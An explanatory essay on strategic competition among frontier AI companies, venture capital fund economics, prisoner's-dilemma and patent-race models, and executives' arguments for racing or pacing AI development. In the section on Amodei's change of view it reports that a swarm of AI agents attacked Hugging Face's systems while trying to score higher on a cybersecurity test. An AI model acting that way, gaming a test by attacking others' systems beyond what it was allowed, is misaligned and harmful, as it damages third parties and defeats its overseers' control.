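# Strategic competition among AI companies and the influence of venture capital on the race

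## The companies, their investors and how the contest compares with chess

The few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached are known in the field as frontier developers. They compete strategically, in that each plans partly around what it expects the others to do. Several spend more than they earn and cover the difference with money from venture capital firms, larger technology companies, state investment funds and, since 2026, stock market investors. Venture capital firms invest in young private companies in return for shares, expecting a few large successes to pay for many failures.

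Critics of the industry hold that rivalry and investors' money together make the companies race, meaning they develop as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise get ahead. The opposite is pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly than possible so that safety work and institutions can keep up. The companies might race because they fear one another, with investors only supplying the money, or because investors demand it. The remedy depends on the cause, since limiting investors would do little about a race that the founders want anyway.

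### Who the frontier developers are

As of December 2026 these are the main frontier developers and their sources of money:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still a private company and sells shares to investors in large rounds. Most of the money in the round that closed in spring 2026 came from Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).
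- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, counts Amazon and Google among its largest shareholders. Its investors in 2026 also included Singapore's state funds GIC and Temasek and asset managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, according to InvestmentNews' *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November.
- Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which pays for it out of advertising and cloud revenue. Even that has limits: Google had announced plans by early June to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*.
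- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays for its models from advertising revenue and borrowing.
- xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023 with money from venture capital firms and sovereign funds, is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. As Ruwitch (2026), in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, reported, the merged company raised its $75 billion on the stock market.
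- The leading Chinese developers draw on more varied sources. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Alibaba pays for its Qwen models from e-commerce and cloud revenue, Moonshot AI has raised venture capital, and Zhipu and MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Google and Meta compete at the frontier without venture capital, which is evidence that a race doesn't need venture investors to start, though they may still make one faster. Some of the investors are also suppliers. Investment or credit that an AI company gets from a firm that also sells it chips or computing is usually called supplier financing. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the first part of the company's 2026 funding round together with a partnership with Amazon and a supply of computing from Nvidia.

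### How a venture capital fund works

*How do private funds provide capital to early-stage companies?*, a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, defines a fund as an entity that pools money from several investors, often called limited partners. In venture capital, these are mostly endowments, pension funds and wealthy families. They supply nearly all the money but have no part in the fund's daily management, including its investment decisions. The venture capital firm, as general partner, chooses the companies and puts in little of its own money. Its median contribution is 1.7% of the fund, according to Carta's *New data*, which draws on the company's records as an administrator of funds and start-up shares.

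In Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025*, the firm running the median fund charges the fund's partners 2% a year while it is investing and keeps 20% of any profit. On a $100 million fund, the fee is $2 million a year, however the investments perform. If the investments return $300 million, the profit is $200 million and the firm keeps $40 million of it. If they return only $60 million, the fund loses $40 million, but the firm's 1.7% share of that loss is about $700,000. The people who choose the companies therefore gain much more from a success than they lose from a failure.

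Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms and found that the average firm looks at 200 companies a year and invests in four. A company that receives investment then raises money in a series of rounds, and founders and investors negotiate a price per share for each round. The company's valuation is that price multiplied by the number of shares.

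In its 2026 round, OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before the new money, and investors committed $122 billion, bringing the valuation to $852 billion. Once all the money arrives, the new investors will own 122/852 of the company, or 14.3%, and someone who held 10% before and bought nothing more will hold 8.6%. The $852 billion valuation applies the price the newest investors accepted for their shares to all the others, and no one has paid that total. The money doesn't have to arrive all at once. Bloomberg reported that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

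Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, whose owners are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes. This protects a fund in a poor outcome without reducing its return in a very good one. Suppose a fund pays $20 million for a fifth of a start-up, with the right to get that sum back first. If a buyer later pays $40 million for the whole company, the fund takes $20 million instead of the $8 million its fifth would bring. If the buyer pays $500 million, the fund converts to ordinary shares and takes $100 million.

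Investors often also get seats on the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive. Gompers and colleagues found that venture capitalists were relatively unwilling to negotiate over board control, the preference just described, or the right to keep their percentage stake by investing in later rounds. They were more flexible on dividends. In the survey, 87% of firms said they give companies strategic guidance. Gompers and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that only about a third of venture-backed companies still have a founder as chief executive when they list on a stock exchange. The survey answers are investors' accounts of their own conduct, mostly with ordinary start-ups, before the giant AI rounds. A founder whom several funds are eager to back can negotiate much better terms.

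Limited partners, such as pension funds, get their money back when someone buys the company or when it sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO) and the fund can sell its own shares. Until then, any gain from a higher valuation exists only on paper. A typical fund lasts about ten years, so its managers have to find one of these exits within that time.

### Why one large success outweighs many failures

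In the example below, a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. The results are invented, but venture investors plan for this lopsided pattern.

| Result | Money in | Money back |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies fail | $50 million | $0 |
| Three return what the fund put in | $30 million | $30 million |
| One returns three times as much | $10 million | $30 million |
| One returns thirty times as much | $10 million | $300 million |
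| All ten | $100 million | $360 million |

Without its gain on the last company, the fund would get back $70 million and lose money. If the managers rescued all five failures, so that each returned its $10 million, the total would rise by $50 million. If they instead helped the best company double in value, the total would rise by $300 million. Suppose a company can choose between a safe plan that triples the investment and a risky one with a one-in-ten chance of returning fifty times the investment and otherwise nothing. The risky plan returns five times the investment on average, so a manager may sensibly urge the company to choose it. The founder and staff, who have only one company, could reasonably prefer the safe plan.

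This arithmetic explains why investors want companies to grow large, but it does not by itself explain why they want them to grow quickly. Investors have reason to hurry if they believe that the first company to arrive will take most of the market. That belief is open to dispute, and Axios judged AI unlikely to be a winner-take-all market. The way funds measure returns can also encourage haste. Gompers and colleagues found that the most common measure is the multiple of the money invested, which ignores time. The second most common is the annual rate of return, which is lower the longer a given gain takes. A tenfold gain equals 58% a year over five years, but 26% a year over ten.

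### Events from 2015 to 2026

- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory.
- 2019: OpenAI sets up a subsidiary that can take investors' money and pay them a capped profit. Microsoft invests $1 billion.
- 2021: Former OpenAI employees, among them Dario and Daniela Amodei, found Anthropic.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: Musk starts xAI. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic.
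- October 2024: OpenAI raises money at a valuation of $157 billion, a figure that reaches $300 billion in March 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026).
- October 2025: OpenAI turns its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic already has this form.
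- February 2026: SpaceX and xAI merge.
- March 2026: OpenAI closes its round at $852 billion.
- 1 June 2026: Anthropic files confidentially for a stock market listing.
- 12 June 2026: SpaceX shares begin trading, an event that Ruwitch (2026), in *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*, expected to make Musk a trillionaire.
- 12 September 2026: Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic shares begin trading. The company raises $107.3 billion, counting a private sale at the same price, which makes it the largest listing on record according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

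Altman gave safety work as the reason for waiting, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and saying he was glad to do the work "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). The remark suggests that he expects public shareholders to be a constraint, but it is a chief executive's own account of a decision that may have had several causes. OpenAI had at least one financial reason to go ahead, since a listing was one of the two conditions for Amazon's $35 billion. But a company that has just raised $122 billion privately can wait, and postponing a sale of shares does not by itself slow the development of models.

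### The prisoner's dilemma

Strategic reasoning means choosing what to do based on what others will probably do. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard example from game theory, the mathematical study of such choices. Police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had kept silent. Here, two AI companies take the suspects' place, and each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pace or to race. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's. Higher numbers are better.

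| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the table, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B paces, A gets 4 instead of 3 because it takes the lead, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced.

When both companies race, the outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. If A alone slows down, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. When both pace, the outcome is not an equilibrium, because either company can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by speeding up. An equilibrium is stable but need not be good for anyone, which is why a chief executive can sincerely wish that everyone would slow down and still refuse to go first.

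The outcome depends on the payoffs, however. Suppose a lead won by racing is worth 2 instead of 4 because it carries such a high risk of disaster, even for the winner. Then a company whose rival paces does best to pace as well (3 against 2), while a company whose rival races still does best to race (1 against 0). The game now has two equilibria, one in which both pace and one in which both race, and each company will pace if it trusts the other to do the same. Which game the companies' leaders are in depends on how much they think a lead is worth and how strongly they believe in the danger.

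### Where the comparison with chess holds and where it fails

Competition among AI companies resembles chess in some ways. When weighing a release date or a share sale, a company head considers how rivals will respond, as a chess player does before a move. The competitors are few and know one another. Position also matters, because a company short of chips or money has fewer good options.

The simplest difference from chess is the number of players, since chess has two and the list above has at least six companies in the United States and China. If there were only two companies, an agreement between them would be enough to set the pace. With six, any two that slow down together have to worry about the other four, and new companies can enter, as xAI did in 2023.

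Chess is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The AI contest is partly zero-sum, because two companies cannot hire the same engineer or install the same chip. But the rivals also own parts of one another. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic and put Amazon's share, from estimates, in the mid-to-high teens. At that percentage, every $100 billion added to Anthropic's value raised the value of Google's stake by about $14 billion. Alphabet then bought more in November, as did Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Constantin. SpaceX, whose xAI competes with Claude, has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing capacity, as InvestmentNews reported. A serious accident could also hurt every company at once. This difference from chess matters more than the number of players, because no bargain in a zero-sum game can leave both sides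 better off. A leader who thought of AI as chess would see no point in discussing a slower pace with a rival, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both companies gain 2 from a pacing agreement that holds.

In chess, both players see the whole board and hide only their plans. AI companies also hide much of their current position, including what their unreleased models can do, how much computing a training run uses and what the safety tests found. In that respect, the contest is closer to poker. A company that lists on the stock market must publish its accounts, but its prospectus contains little information about a model still in training.

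AI companies respond to one another's public moves in turn, as chess players do. Berkowitz and Phifer wrote that Altman's postponement left the next move to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had warned on the same day that AI development needed to slow. Anthropic listed its shares ten weeks later. But research decisions are in effect simultaneous, as in the payoff table, because a company commits to a training run or a data centre months or years before it learns what its rivals have chosen.

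Unlike the rules of chess, which are fixed during a game and outside the players' control, the rules of the AI contest change, sometimes at the companies' request. OpenAI changed its legal form twice between 2015 and 2025. Axios reported that in the first days of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centres, and companies were waiting for a presidential order that might require them to show new models to the government before release. A company can therefore gain by lobbying for a rule as well as by building a better model.

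The comparison with chess fails most seriously over who bears the losses, because a defeat in chess does not harm the spectators. Altman, arguing for caution, spoke of the risk of "losing control of the future to AI", which would harm people who never joined the contest. Investors don't do the research either, but they choose their risk and can lose no more than they paid. This applies both to venture capital funds and to the small savers for whom Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

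The payoff table has the same gap, because it has no number for the public. If customers bought more when both companies raced, mutual racing might give each company 5 instead of 1. The companies would then have no dilemma, since both would race and get the best result in the table. But if their racing also exposed everyone else to a danger worth −20, the total for the companies and the public would be −10, compared with 6 if both had paced and the public had lost nothing.

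## What founders and investors say about why they race

The leaders of several frontier developers, and some of their investors, have written about how much a lead in AI is worth and how dangerous they think the technology is. They give three main reasons for moving fast: careful companies must stay in front, speed does good in itself, and no company can safely slow down unless its rivals do too. Many give more than one of these reasons.

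### Staying in front to set an example

Dario Amodei has argued that people who consider AI dangerous should still build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that staying out of the field would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's "middle way" is to develop AI carefully, succeed commercially and get companies to compete on safety.

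One premise of this argument is that many others can build powerful AI, so one company's absence would not prevent it. Another is that the danger depends on what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster. If both premises are true, a careful company can do good by joining the race, as long as it also changes how the others behave.

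Amodei calls that influence a "race to the top". Other companies can copy the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to hire the same people. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he wrote, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is one side's anecdote, and a company can show interest to a job candidate without changing how it trains its models.

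Amodei also conceded that, while a leading company does more to raise the others' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". That acceleration could cancel the safety benefit. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of an AI disaster would be 10% without Anthropic. If Anthropic's example improves practice everywhere and cuts the risk by a third, the chance drops to 6.7%. But if competition from Anthropic also shortens the time available for safety work and raises the risk by half, the chance is back at 10%. Nobody has measured either effect, and Amodei's evidence is his own reading of the company's record.

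Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy draws rivals into two races, one towards better practice and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the gains in practice don't justify the race to superintelligence. He also points out that Amodei believes a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. That view weakens the case for leading the race more than the case for taking part in it.

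For years Amodei did not want the industry to slow down. He thought a pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He gave two reasons for changing his mind in September 2026. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

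He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
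- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Training would continue under this plan, but companies would take the time to make their models safe and let the evaluators confirm it. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that, on the day of the company's stock market listing, Amodei compared it to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour, could now go 200 and chooses 90.

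The plan also has a limit outside the companies' control. Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. With a nine-month lead, for example, they could slow down by at most nine months in total. He therefore supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China to protect that lead. When ChinaTalk asked how this fitted with his worry about racing, he said that the two aren't really opposed, and that he worried about a contest in which the United States and China were equally matched. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed about chips but doubted that treating China as an adversary would lead to good outcomes. He took Amodei's January 2026 essay as a commitment to racing, because Amodei argued in it that others would go ahead regardless.

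### Speed as a good in itself

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued for developing AI quickly in two influential 2023 essays. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argued that AI would extend human abilities in every field, and he called the idea that it might decide to kill humanity a category error. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder".

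Suppose AI would end a disease that kills a million people a year, so that each year of delay means a million more deaths. A one-year delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people alive by more than 0.0125 percentage points. Andreessen can recommend full speed because he puts that chance at practically zero. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, writes that he feels the urgency personally, but he reaches a different conclusion from Andreessen mainly because he thinks the danger is real.

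Andreessen also argued that restraint protects the companies already in front. He compared it to the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because they profited from it. He said the bootleggers of AI are chief executives who want the government to approve a few suppliers and shut out start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. He wanted large companies, start-ups and open-source projects all to build as fast as they could.

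Rules can have this effect without anyone intending it. If safety tests cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but all of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. Andreessen also has an interest, because his firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI as well as in many small AI companies. It gains when the industry grows quickly and loses when rules burden start-ups.

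His last argument was that the greatest risk of all was China winning in AI. Others repeated it when Amodei published his September essay. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump administration official, spent that day promoting the argument that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which would sell more chips in a faster race, had spoken against slowing down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) noted his remarks with approval.

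The China argument also appeals to leaders who want more caution. *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Altman presented the race as one between democracies and authoritarian states. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up.

How cautious the United States can be depends on the size of its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one and growing. An advantage that large would leave room for some safety work, although computing power is only one part of the contest and the estimate may be out of date. The people who argue that America must race China may also profit from that argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the argument, lists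 contracts worth up to $10 billion for the software company Palantir and a $249 million defence deal for the AI company Scale.

The heads of the largest technology companies give a plainer reason for racing, which is that they consider being late a bigger risk than overspending. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was much greater than the risk of investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, said on the Access podcast in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk. He argued that if superintelligence came in three years and Meta had planned for five, the company would miss what he considers the most important technology of the age. Executives can reason this way without believing that speed is good for the public.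 Venture capitalists reason similarly when they accept many failures for the sake of one large success.

The writer Cory Doctorow, a critic of the industry, explained the same haste differently in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025). He argued that investors pay more for shares in companies they expect to grow, but a company that already dominates its market has little room to grow. Its managers therefore need a new growth story to keep the share price up, and AI is the latest one. Andreessen fears that rules would shelter the incumbents from competition, whereas in Doctorow's account they promote AI so hard because they are dominant. If he is right, pressure from shareholders can push companies to race even when they can pay for their models without investors' money. But his explanation fits Google and Meta better than OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still growing quickly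 in 2026.

### A race that no company can leave alone

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. But they said each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ..." (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

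Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to their statement, the world lacks both the technical and the political tools a slowdown would require.

According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), the statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and from smaller venture-backed laboratories such as Thinking Machines. Amodei was among them. A copy of the launch list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. The programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist,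 Jakub Pachocki.

These numbers show that the worry reaches well beyond a few dissenters, but not that most staff share it. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees in November. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. The moderate wording probably attracted people who disagree about how soon to slow down. Axios reported that Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, went much further than the shared text and wrote that "to survive" the field must coordinate to slow down.

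In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic said at the time that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued in its own report that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September, Pachocki called racing forward at all costs "absurd" for anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

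Altman described the race as one in which companies know little about each other's work. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's listing, an interviewer asked him about Anthropic's safety practices. He replied that he didn't know and that "they also don't really know what we're doing" (Katz 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). He called the "race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing and asked for more caution.

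Not knowing what a rival is doing can cause a race even between companies that would both prefer to pace. In one version of the game, mutual pacing is worth 3 to each company, racing while the rival paces is worth 2, mutual racing 1, and pacing while the rival races 0. If the rival paces with probability *p*, a company that paces gets 3*p* on average, and one that races gets 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Pacing is better only if 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, so *p* must be above one half. A company that cannot see what its rival is doing may guess that *p* is lower and race, even though the rival would have paced.

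A single company can still act alone. Anthropic accepted outside evaluators on its own, and in November it delayed a training run by at least six weeks to improve security and safety (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Sacks made this point when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. A defender of the companies could answer that a company can withstand a six-week delay but perhaps not a year-long one. How much a company can slow down depends on its lead, which outsiders can hardly measure.

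### What the founders of OpenAI wrote in private

Public essays are written to persuade, so private emails make a useful comparison. Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, arguing that they had abandoned the nonprofit purpose for which he gave them money. In *Musk v. Altman* and the public dispute around it, both sides released emails from OpenAI's early years.

Altman gave the "someone will build it" argument when he first approached Musk by email in May 2015. He wrote that humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a kind of Manhattan Project and promised to support regulation. He had expressed the same view of the danger publicly three months earlier, in a blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according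 to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

The founders presented OpenAI differently when they announced it that December, writing that they wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In November, Musk had privately advised them to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, because the smaller sum would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. The announcement said that donors had committed $1 billion. OpenAI later reported that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others.

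The emails and the public statements differ most over openness. The announcement said OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. A few weeks later, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the research director, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever was partly worried about safety, because an unscrupulous developer could copy published methods.

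By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing they needed, and they discussed forming a company that could take investment. Musk wanted control of it. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, told him that they shared his fear of an AI dictatorship under Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, so it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator. In early 2018 Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company Tesla, which he called the only path with any hope of matching Google. In December 2018, after he had left the board, he wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering beside Google unless it changed dramatically, and that it needed "billions per year immediately."

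In these messages, the founders first wanted to catch a rival, then looked for large investors to help them do it. OpenAI had no venture investors to satisfy in 2015, but its founders were already planning around Google. This is good evidence that rivalry can start a race without investors' demands, though it doesn't show what happened once the investors had come in. Personal gain also played some part. In a 2017 diary entry, made public through the lawsuit in January 2026, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

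The emails are more candid than the essays, but each side released the ones that helped its case. The writers were also trying to persuade one another. When Altman wrote to Musk about Google, he knew that Musk feared the company, and Musk had a reason to call OpenAI's position hopeless because he was offering Tesla as the rescue. The emails come from OpenAI's early years, so they aren't evidence of how the leaders of Anthropic, Google or Meta reasoned in private.

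### Whether calls for regulation serve the leaders

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over the rules to make them serve the industry instead of the public. Critics accuse AI leaders who ask for regulation of seeking this. When Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. After Amodei's September essay, Sacks wrote that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" if the companies did not slow down voluntarily.

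Karpf (2026), who wants stronger regulation, made the charge from the opposite political direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He accepted that Amodei is sincere and agreed that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others.

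Karpf's most specific objection is to the outside evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argued that evaluators who depend on a company for access, and earn a fraction of what its employees do, will eventually apply for jobs there. If they were paid similar salaries, the money would have to come from funders who are themselves deeply invested in Anthropic. He compared the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud. A law that gave the evaluators public funding and legal powers would answer most of this objection to voluntary supervision.

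Amodei's November proposals answer part of the charge. He wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that companies that comply with it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who criticises Amodei on much else, strongly agreed with both points. A company that only wanted to shelter behind regulation would probably ask instead for a single national rule and protection from lawsuits.

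Altman wants to regulate only frontier models. He opposes licences for models a generation or two behind, even if some harm results, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of an interview he gave to Politico. This would spare most start-ups the cost of compliance, but not those trying to reach the frontier. In the same interview, he accused Anthropic of wanting a single laboratory to control the technology and hand out its benefits. Altman is a rival of Anthropic, however, and Amodei's plan relies on common rules for all frontier developers.

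Amodei and Altman could gain from their proposals and still be right, but the gain affects how far their word can be trusted. When Anthropic listed its shares, each of its seven co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion, and employees together held an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A 10% fall in the share price would cost each founder more than $2 billion. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price would react and investors would have reason to pressure the company. Amodei promised on the same day not to bend to business or political pressure.

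Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight. One example is Amodei's admission that Anthropic's lead speeds up the whole field, which weakens his own case. Another came from Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned and wrote in September that both Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Huamani reported. Altman had much less to lose when he called for caution on the eve of a rival's listing.

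Few of these leaders say they are hurrying because of their investors, but a chief executive who is selling shares, or expects to, has good reason not to blame them. Amodei blames "commercial incentives" in general, and Altman has said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

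## Models in which each company chooses its speed once

AI companies face rivalry and receive investors' money at the same time, so it is hard to tell from their history how much each speeds up the race. In a mathematical model, an economist can change one and hold the other fixed, though the results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions. The simplest models assume that each company chooses one speed at the start and keeps it until one of them wins.

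### Patent races

Economists developed models of this kind in the 1970s for companies competing to patent the same invention. Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, assumed several identical companies that each pay for their research in a single sum at the start. A larger sum raises the company's hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the invention if it hasn't done so yet. The date of success is random, and the first company to succeed takes the whole prize.

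Loury found that each company spends more than is best for the group because it ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' chances of winning. Too many companies also enter the race. As their number grows, each one spends less, but the invention still arrives sooner because more companies are looking for it.

In *Market structure and innovation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) assume that companies pay a fixed sum to enter and then a running cost until one of them succeeds. With this change, each company spends more when it has more rivals, which reverses one of Loury's results. A company with fast rivals expects a short race, so it will not have to pay a high running cost for long. In Loury's model, a company spends the same amount however long the race lasts, so a fast rival only makes that spending less likely to pay off. AI companies have both kinds of cost, since they pay for most of a data centre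 in advance, while salaries and rented computing are running costs.

### A worked example with two companies

This illustration uses the Lee and Wilde set-up without the entry fee, and its numbers are invented. Two companies choose hazards h₁ and h₂. The prize is V, the running cost is c·h²/2 a year, and the discount rate, which measures how much less a sum is worth for each year of waiting, is r. While the race lasts, company 1 expects to gain h₁·V − c·h₁²/2 a year. The race ends at the rate h₁ + h₂, so the whole race is worth this to company 1:

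U₁ = (h₁·V − c·h₁²/2) / (r + h₁ + h₂)

If company 1 speeds up slightly, it becomes more likely to win V now, but it pays a marginal cost of c·h₁ and gives up the value of staying in the race, U₁. Its best speed is the one at which these balance, so that V − c·h₁ = U₁. Since the companies are identical, both choose the same h in equilibrium. Putting h in place of h₁ and h₂ and multiplying out gives:

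(3/2)·c·h² − (V − c·r)·h − r·V = 0

With V = 100, r = 0.1 and c = 200, this becomes 300h² − 80h − 10 = 0, so h is about 0.36 a year.

A single owner of both companies would maximise the sum of their values, 2(h·V − c·h²/2)/(r + 2h). The best speed satisfies c·h² + c·r·h − r·V = 0, or 200h² + 20h − 10 = 0, which gives h of about 0.18. The single owner goes slower than rivals would because a win for one of its teams ends the other's chance. Winning is worth 100 but ends a race worth 64 to the single owner, so it accepts a marginal cost of only 36, compared with 72 for a rival, whose own part in the race is worth 28.

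If investors pay half of the running cost, c falls to 100 for each company. The equation for two rivals becomes 150h² − 90h − 10 = 0, and h rises to about 0.70. The expected wait for the first success is 1/(2h).

| | Hazard of each company | Expected wait | Running cost of both, including investors' part | Value to each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of both | 0.18 | 2.8 years | 6 a year | 32 |
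| Two rivals | 0.36 | 1.4 years | 26 a year | 28 |
| Two rivals, investors pay half | 0.70 | 0.7 years | 97 a year | 30 |

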